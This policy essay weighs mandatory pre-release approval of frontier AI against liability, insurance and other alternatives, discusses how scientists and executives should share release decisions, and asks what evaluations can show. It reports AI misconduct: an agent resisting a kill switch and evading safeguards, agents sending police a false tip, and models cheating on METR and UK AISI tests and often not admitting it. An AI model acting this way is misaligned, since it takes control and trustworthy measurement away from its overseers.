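Some people would let a developer release a model whenever it chooses and leave customers, courts and insurers to deal with any harm. The best-known of them is David Sacks, who ran AI policy in the White House until March 2026 and still advises President Trump. In a September post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He wrote that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punished models that behaved unpredictably.

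Analysts at free-market think tanks, some start-up founders and defenders of open-weight models share much of this view. They argue that requiring approval would delay the people who defend networks, let officials act against companies they dislike and help large developers exclude small ones. They add that the requirement could not bind foreign or open-weight models.

### The order that Trump postponed

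Many people who oppose approval do not oppose testing, and the dispute behind Executive Order 14409 shows where the two positions differ. Trump had invited AI executives to watch him sign an earlier draft on 21 May 2026, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. The draft made testing voluntary and ruled out licensing. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump shortly before he cancelled. Even after officials wrote the ban on licensing into the draft, Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

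Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners, instead of up to 90, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The opponents had shortened the testing period but not stopped the programme. Sacks's worry was reasonable, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request later that month, before officials had finished the voluntary framework.

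Most of the industry did not share his objection to the draft. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary vetting, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) found broad support for testing among technology companies. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google had told the administration in 2025 that the Commerce Department could lead in creating voluntary evaluations. Google wanted regulation itself to focus on specific applications.

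Illia Polosukhin, who co-founded the AI and blockchain company NEAR Protocol, said that encryption and decentralisation offered more reliable security than government certification or model reviews by outside committees (Jones, 2025, *As EU cracks down on AI*). Encryption can keep a hospital's data private while a model processes it, but it can't show whether the model's advice is sound.

Trump's supporters also disagree. Days before the postponed ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to make testing mandatory. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said in September that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

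### Delay for defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws, and defenders are safe only if they repair a flaw before someone exploits it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws. If officials hold back a model like that for two months, attackers with a comparable tool have two more months to find the same flaws. OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 for this reason.

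Sacks applies the same reasoning to competition with China. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in a June interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He expects long delays because models would have to queue. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the proposed industry body "a DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices notorious for their queues.

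Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, gave a reason to expect such queues when he observed that developers had recently released six models in three months (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, but about two if each took 30. The American testing centre could probably manage two better than six, so the change that the opponents won in June made the programme more practical.

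Defenders can get access before the public, however, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. An approval law could allow the same during a review. The delay would then disadvantage defenders who were not selected for early access, such as a small water utility. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that organisations left out might be less prepared for new attacks.

The delays in 2026 were also short, at 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Fable 5. Opponents have offered little evidence of how many attacks such short delays allowed. Earlier access helps only operators who can install repairs safely, which many apparently struggled to do in November. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that not having a settled review could itself cause delay, because large companies and infrastructure operators may hesitate to use a model whose risks they cannot judge.

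### Power over disliked companies

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the part of the June order that gives officials a say in choosing trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, he warned that this could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that such open-ended orders could extend officials' control beyond security to content.

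Sacks expects Democrats to go further. In November he predicted that they would create a federal department that would block a model's release until its developer had addressed officials' complaints about misinformation. The result would be "a surveillance and censorship state", in words quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

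China's rules are the best evidence for the fear of censorship, because its tests before release cover political content. The main American bills deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so officials who wanted to censor a model would have to interpret the law more broadly than it was written or persuade Congress to change it. Some politicians want an agency with wider powers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or shutdown. How far such an agency could censor models would depend on the grounds the law set for using those powers.

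The recent cases that critics cite happened without any approval law. Under existing powers, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Sacks himself defended the Fable 5 suspension the day after it began.

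Rejecting an approval law would leave officials with the informal powers they used in June. To be consistent, opponents of official discretion would also have to ask Congress to limit those powers.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Anthropic's draft bill would count any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. He argues that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and burden start-ups that cannot afford large legal departments.

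The argument is strongest over the long term, because computing gets cheaper while a fixed threshold stays the same. If a given budget buys twice as much computing every two years, it will buy ten times as much in a little under seven years, so a start-up that can afford 10^24 operations today will cross the threshold without spending more. Legislators can fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by adding a test based on spending, as the FRONTIER Act does for its audits. Sacks conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

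Some people who want regulation also distrust the companies asking for it. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, supports the EU's duties on developers but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it suspicious that American developers called for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Both told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that they think many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

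Anthropic is trying to shape the law. Besides drafting a bill, it raised its quarterly lobbying spending from $360,000 in early 2025 to $1.6 million in early 2026, according to Görgen. But opponents of approval have commercial interests too. Görgen points out that Musk's AI company stood to gain from the collapse of the May order, and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has promoted open models that compete with Anthropic's. A rule may benefit the company that proposed it and still protect the public, so the motives on each side do little to settle whether approval should be required before release.

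Having no rules may not help small companies either. Richard Whitt, a former policy counsel at Google, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Largely Cheers Trump Hands Off Approach to AI* (2025) that a hands-off approach "hands the keys over to the largest companies". At the same event, John Mitchell of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, proposed regulating the uses of AI instead of the models, partly to protect smaller firms. But this could hurt smaller firms, because a start-up that built a hospital product on Claude would have to prove the product safe, while Anthropic, which knows far more about the model, might not have to prove anything.

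### Foreign and open-weight models

In the spring of 2026 Sacks predicted that Chinese models, and others that anyone could train, would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He concluded that the United States should strengthen its own systems instead of restricting its own companies. The six months have passed, and estimates of the overall gap between open-weight and leading closed American models are close to what he expected. In September the software organisation Mozilla put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also puts it at about four months for 2026. These figures are averages across many abilities, so the gap in hacking may be larger or smaller.

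A four-month gap between closed models and equally capable open-weight ones limits what approval can achieve. Suppose a closed American model is ready on 1 March and an open-weight equivalent will appear on 1 July. If a 60-day review delays the American model until 30 April, defenders who must wait for general release get about two months to prepare instead of four. If they have access during the review, they keep the full four months, and attackers can't use the American model for the first two. The gap is therefore a strong argument for short reviews and early access for defenders, but a weaker one for having no review.

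An American approval law could still apply to open-weight models from American developers. It would be especially valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once the developer has published the parameters. Meta argued in a 2025 submission, quoted in International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*, that open models are "essential for the US to win the AI race against China". If American companies stopped publishing them, customers who wanted open models might choose Chinese ones, and the approval law would do little to reduce the danger.

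Open-weight models also have an advantage for infrastructure. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if the developer or the government suddenly withdraws the service, as happened with Fable 5, and no update takes effect until the hospital installs it. But a flaw remains in each copy until its operator replaces it. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that people also distribute versions modified to stop refusing harmful requests. An American authority could not stop anyone abroad from modifying a Chinese model in this way and using it against American hospitals.

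### What would replace approval

The alternatives to approval are gradual access, incident reports, withdrawal, liability and insurance. Gradual access lets a developer find faults while few people are using the model, and gives it a reason to fix them before selling to more customers. But the developer decides when to widen access, and a small preview can miss faults that appear only at scale. For example, a preview with 20 trusted partners would probably not reveal problems caused by thousands of agents reacting to one another.

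Incident reports help other developers and operators avoid known faults, and fear of bad publicity gives a company a reason to be careful. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The White House replied that such notification was "not optional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Without penalties for silence, however, an honest company may attract more lawsuits and criticism than one that hides its failures. Reports also come too late for the first victims, which matters most if the first incident is a national one. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", so reports may come too late for the next model as well.

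Withdrawing a system after release limits harm that builds up slowly, and the prospect of losing sales gives the developer a reason to prevent such harm. Withdrawal is much less effective when an agent can damage thousands of computers before anyone notices. The shutdown mechanism may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it manually.

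Sacks relies most heavily on liability, which is meant to make developers careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause harm costing *H*, a court would make the developer pay with probability *q*, and the developer can pay at most *A*. The developer's expected bill is *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*, while the expected harm to the public is *p* × *H*.

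Suppose a small developer with $200 million in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million. But the developer can pay no more than its assets, so if there is a 50% chance that a court would make it pay, its expected bill is 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $1 million. A $10 million test that removed the risk would be well worth its cost to the public, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. A larger company could pay more, though even its assets might not cover the harm from a long national power cut.

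A court is less likely to make the developer pay when harm spreads across networks. A victim may have to show which agent caused the damage, which model it ran on and whether the developer, the operator or the user was at fault. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product, and they often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the victim has no contract with the defendant.

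European law will make some claims easier from 9 December 2026, when it begins treating standalone software as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A victim will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The new rules compensate individuals for injury and certain losses of property and data, so a hospital could not use them to recover its own lost income. The rules also apply alongside the AI Act, which includes a power to withdraw dangerous models.

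Liability and approval can exist together. In September Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". But under the proposals that Amodei published on 30 November, companies that followed the new safety rules would remain liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Google argued in its 2025 submission that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". That exemption would weaken liability, because a developer whose model helped a customer attack a power grid might owe nothing. Anyone who prefers liability to approval therefore has reason to oppose it.

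Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of money. An insurer can charge a careless developer more and demand tests before it offers cover, which gives the developer a reason to take care before any harm occurs. If the law required every developer to have insurance, an insurer could stop a release by refusing cover. That would be a form of approval by a private company.

Insurers set their prices largely from past claims, and frontier models have produced few. Insurers also depend on most customers not having a disaster at the same time, but a failure in a model that customers share can affect them all at once. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An operator might therefore have no cover for the attack it fears most.

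American nuclear law shows how governments can extend insurance to very large accidents. Since 1957 reactor owners have had to carry private insurance, and a later amendment requires all of them to contribute if one has an accident that costs more than its policy covers. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law generally limits the owners' liability to that amount. Owners still need a federal licence to operate a reactor.

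## Executives and scientists in the release decision

A company, regulator or insurer that decides on a release depends on some people who understand the evidence and others who answer for the result. They may disagree, for example when the scientists who tested a model think it is too dangerous but the executive who has to approve the release thinks the risk is worth taking. Each organisation therefore needs a rule about who judges the evidence, who accepts the risk and who can stop the release.

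### How likely the harm is, and whether it is acceptable

Deciding whether to release a system requires a factual estimate of how likely it is to cause harm and how much, and a value judgement about whether that risk is acceptable and to whom.

Suppose a model that dispatches ambulances faster would save 80 lives a year. Scientists estimate that it also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a national failure that would kill 5,000 people, which is an average of 50 deaths a year. Someone who looks only at averages would release it. Someone else could accept every figure and still refuse, because a country may be unable to cope with 5,000 deaths at once, or because most of the lives saved are in cities and most of the deaths would be in remote areas. Knowing how the model works helps scientists improve the estimates, but it gives them no special authority to choose between these two positions.

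The two questions are harder to separate when the evidence is incomplete. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values entirely out of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, he reasoned, so scientists must judge how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. OpenAI's finding that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra was factual, but treating it as a reason to slow down was a choice about who should get the benefit of the doubt. A deciding body can make that choice in advance by publishing a standard of proof, then ask its scientists only whether the evidence meets it.

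### Four rules for disagreement

If scientists only advise, executives can release a model over their objections. If scientists hold a veto, they can stop the release by objecting, but it goes ahead if they are still undecided on the release date. If both groups must approve the release, it does not go ahead while either is undecided. Scientists can also report directly to an outside authority, such as a regulator or a legislature, so that executives cannot keep a disagreement private.

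The table compares the rules using invented figures. Scientists shown a dangerous model object 60% of the time, cannot decide 30% of the time and approve it 10% of the time. Shown a safe one, they object 5% of the time, cannot decide 25% of the time and approve it 70% of the time. The executives always want to release the model, but if they are free to choose, they accept half of the objections.

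| Rule | If scientists object | If scientists cannot decide | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists advise | Executives choose | Executives choose | 70% | 2.5% |
| Scientists hold a veto | No release | Release | 40% | 5% |
| Both must agree | No release | No release | 10% | 30% |
| Scientists report to an outside authority | The authority hears the objection | The authority hears the doubts | Depends on the authority | Depends on the authority |

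The first three rules would rank in the same order with other figures, as long as the executives want to release. But each rule also changes how people behave. Executives who can ignore advice have little reason to pay for more of it. A chief executive who faces a veto has a reason to appoint someone who seldom objects, while the person holding the veto has the same reasons for caution as an official who must approve a release. When an executive and a scientist must both sign, each may rely on the other to have checked properly. If scientists report to an outside authority, colleagues may become guarded around them.

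Requiring joint agreement is also dangerous when a company applies it to withdrawals, because a faulty model would stay on sale until both the executives and the scientists agreed to remove it. A company that wants joint agreement before release should therefore let either group stop a model afterwards.

OpenAI's framework gives its safety group an advisory role. Anthropic pairs its chief executive with a Responsible Scaling Officer, which is closer to joint agreement, although both people work for the company.

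### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their flight data. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

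The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the argument that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had found much more soot behind the seals after the coldest flight than after one at 75°F. NASA managers asked him to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not go against the contractor's advice.

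Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol told NASA that it supported the launch.

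Hardy's remark implies that NASA needed Thiokol's agreement. But Thiokol's managers gave that agreement, so the engineers were only advisers. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening it "had to prove to them that we weren't ready". NASA's managers had reversed the burden of proof, apparently without anyone announcing it, and nobody could prove that the seals would fail.

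Lund and Mason recalled that differences over what the data meant were a matter of judgement, and so management had to decide. That reasoning is mistaken, because people who understand seals should judge whether cold seals close too slowly, even if they are unsure of the answer. Managers were entitled to decide how much risk to take, and Boisjoly told the commission that he would never deny them that right.

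The most senior NASA managers did not know that engineers had opposed the Challenger launch, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. They also did not know that the manager of the booster project had restricted launches because of the seals and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

NASA lost another seven astronauts when the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. The board that investigated recommended an independent technical authority at NASA, with its own money and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, so a project manager could no longer both impose and waive a restriction.

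NASA gave its engineers a more independent voice after that, but not the final decision. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have taken shelter in the International Space Station. The flight was safe, though that does not prove Griffin was right. But unlike his predecessors in 1986, he had heard the objection, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk.

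### The approval of aducanumab

Executives who overrule scientists may be scientists themselves. Biogen, an American drug company, stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 because an independent analysis predicted that they would fail. It then re-examined the data with FDA staff, and one of the trials looked successful. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers about the evidence. None recommended approval, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

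After the FDA's own statisticians also raised doubts in 2019, they received no more invitations to the agency's working group with Biogen. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers, which the statisticians first saw two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review found that the document had not given the statisticians' view equal weight.

In April 2021 a council of FDA experts also responded unfavourably. Within three weeks, officials switched to accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if it changes a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab reduced plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Officials now had to decide whether having less plaque would probably help patients, rather than whether patients declined more slowly.

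Officials never put this new question to the outside advisers or the council. The head of the FDA's neuroscience office had told the advisers that the agency was not using plaque in that way. At a meeting on 26 April, several of the FDA's most senior officials supported approval, but the head of biostatistics objected that the evidence could not justify any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned.

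The FDA told Good Morning America that it based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data. It defended its frequent contact with Biogen as part of its job (Fortune, 2022). It also told the House committees that it had used trial results for two similar drugs, some of which came out after the advisers met. One of those drugs, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial. That result gives some support to the FDA's assumption that reducing plaque would help patients, but it does not show that aducanumab worked. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

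FDA officials had the legal power to decide how much uncertainty to accept for patients with few other treatments, but they were wrong to change the factual question without asking the advisers again. Giving the advisers a veto might not have prevented this. If the veto had covered only approval based on the evidence they were shown, officials could have avoided it by relying on different evidence. A scientific veto therefore has to apply to the release itself, whatever grounds the executives give for it.

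### Reports that superiors cannot edit

American law protects the technical assessment of nuclear weapons from the people who receive it. Every year the heads of the three national security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, must assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons for which they are responsible. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* gives the current text of the statute. The procedure has four main steps:

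1. Each director sets up a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the assessment and gives its findings to the director.
2. By 1 December the director sends a report to the Secretary of Energy. It must summarise the red team's findings, say whether any problem can be resolved only by an underground nuclear test, and identify anything that made an accurate assessment harder.
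3. By 1 February the Secretaries of Energy and Defense send each report to the President "without change". They may attach comments.
4. By 15 March the President forwards everything to Congress. If the President does not, the directors must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March.

The directors cannot order a nuclear test or withdraw a weapon. They answer the factual question, and elected politicians decide what to do. A Secretary who disagrees with a director can tell the President but cannot rewrite the director's report, so the President and Congress see both opinions. If Thiokol's engineers had held a similar right, their advice would have reached NASA's senior managers before the launch.

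The procedure has weaknesses. The reports are classified, so the public cannot check whether anyone acts on them. The directors depend on the government for their laboratories' budgets, which might tempt some to reassure officials and others to find problems that need money to fix. A yearly report suits slow-changing weapons better than AI models that developers replace every few months.

An AI law could require the scientist in charge of testing to write an assessment before each major release. Outside experts would challenge the assessment, and the chief executive would have to forward it unaltered to the board and a regulator.

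### What OpenAI's board was told

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive in 2022 and 2023, but it did not always know what the company was releasing. Helen Toner, a director at the time, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She told a court in 2026 that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

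Some of the information the board did receive seems to have been wrong. According to insider accounts reported by the journalist Keach Hagey and summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Fortune reports that Toner has complained more generally that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

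Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence under oath in May 2026. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from review by the deployment safety board (Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the jury decided in OpenAI's favour (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The case was about OpenAI becoming a for-profit business, so the verdict does not settle whether her account is right.

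The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Toner said the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). But directors cannot judge whether a release is safe if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the GPT-4 test in India among the events that worried the directors. The board's safety committee still gets its reports from company leaders, and the published rules do not guarantee it an unedited assessment from the scientists.

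### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, or for scientists to have more power over their own companies' releases.

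Both executives and scientists signed the statement. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Most employees did not sign. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because they cover all kinds of employees and rely on LinkedIn for total staff numbers.

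The signatories also disagreed with each other. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of progress belong to democratic processes, not individual companies.

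A copy of the list of signers made on 28 July, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. The anonymous signers may have feared their employers or wanted to avoid publicity. The largest companies' leaders supported the statement, so an employee who opposed a particular release would presumably have more to fear than these signers did.

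### Resigning and reporting

A scientist who loses an argument inside a company can resign. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. The letter did not object to a particular model, so an operator could not have used it to decide whether to install one. Resigning also removes a sceptic from the next release decision. The main effect of a resignation may be that outsiders learn a disagreement exists, but they must still find out elsewhere what it was about.

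Reporting a danger to the authorities can be more useful, but American law gives limited protection to people who do. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many AI dangers are not illegal. They recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

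In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is a warning to other employees, who know that retaliation would be hard to prove.

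California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, even when no law has been broken, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Its protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who found a dangerous fault while working on something else might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

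A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

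Even a good whistleblower law depends on a scientist choosing to come forward, at some personal risk. The directors of the weapons laboratories don't have to decide whether to speak up, because the law requires them to report every year whether or not anything is wrong. A routine duty to report would also make it harder for a company to single out a dissenter, since every release would require an assessment.

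### Objections to giving scientists more power

Scientists at AI companies have financial interests too. Many own shares whose value depends on successful releases, as Kokotajlo did. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. A sale planned for soon afterwards would have let staff sell shares at a high price. Many probably had other reasons, such as loyalty or anger at the board's poor explanation, but it is hard to treat employees as neutral judges after this episode. Some scientists may also have the opposite bias, because evidence of a danger brings attention and money to research on it.

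Disagreement among scientists makes a veto hard to design. Suppose ten scientists review a model and any one can stop its release. If each wrongly objects to a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others, they will stop 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of safe models. Requiring a majority would almost eliminate these false alarms, but it could overrule the one specialist who understood the fault. Giving the veto to a single chief scientist avoids both problems, but it gives much of the power to whoever appoints the chief scientist.

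Scientists also lack a public mandate to decide what risk hospital patients should bear, and so do executives. This is a reason to give that decision to someone who answers to the people at risk, rather than to a chief executive. That could be a public authority or, for a particular use, an operator's authorising official and regulator.

The objection that scientists are unelected has less force on factual questions, such as whether a model failed a test. A scientific veto is therefore easier to defend if it covers only whether the evidence meets a public authority's published standard. A scientist could then stop a release because nobody had tested the model's behaviour on a power grid, but not because the scientist personally found the remaining risk unacceptable. Executives would still have to accept that risk in their own names, and could refuse a release that the scientists had passed.

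If scientists' assessments go unaltered to an outside authority, the scientists do not have to agree or decide for the public, and each can put a dissent on record. But the nuclear version works only if the President and Congress read the reports and use the powers they already have, and CAISSI has no such powers over a release.

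## What tests before release can show

A licensing authority, a scientist with a veto and a hospital's authorising official would all have to decide largely from test results, so their approval would be only as reliable as the tests. Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the industry's evaluations are sufficient, although he counts them among the best evidence the industry has.

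### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do when instructed to. Tendency tests measure whether it misbehaves without being asked. Safeguard tests measure how well its refusals, and the classifiers around it, withstand attempts to bypass them. A model might be able to break into a power company's network and never do so unprompted, but still do it for a criminal who had bypassed its safeguards. An approver therefore needs all three kinds of test.

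A model that completes an attack in a realistic simulation can probably carry out similar attacks elsewhere, so success in a capability test is strong evidence of what the model can do. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model too little time, money or help. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

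On 1 December the institute announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's reservations about its test. The network had no security staff to respond to the attack, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. So the test doesn't prove that either model could break into a well-defended utility. But the institute regards the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them.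 An official who had relied on the institute's prediction would have underestimated both models.

Cheating can make a capability score hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

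| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed approval under two of METR's rules but not under its usual one. METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is a reasonable judgement, but an approver should know that METR did not base it on its own measurement.

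UK AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and reports that models often didn't admit it afterwards. The institute's staff read the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating published scores. UK AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it can't rule out undetected cheating.

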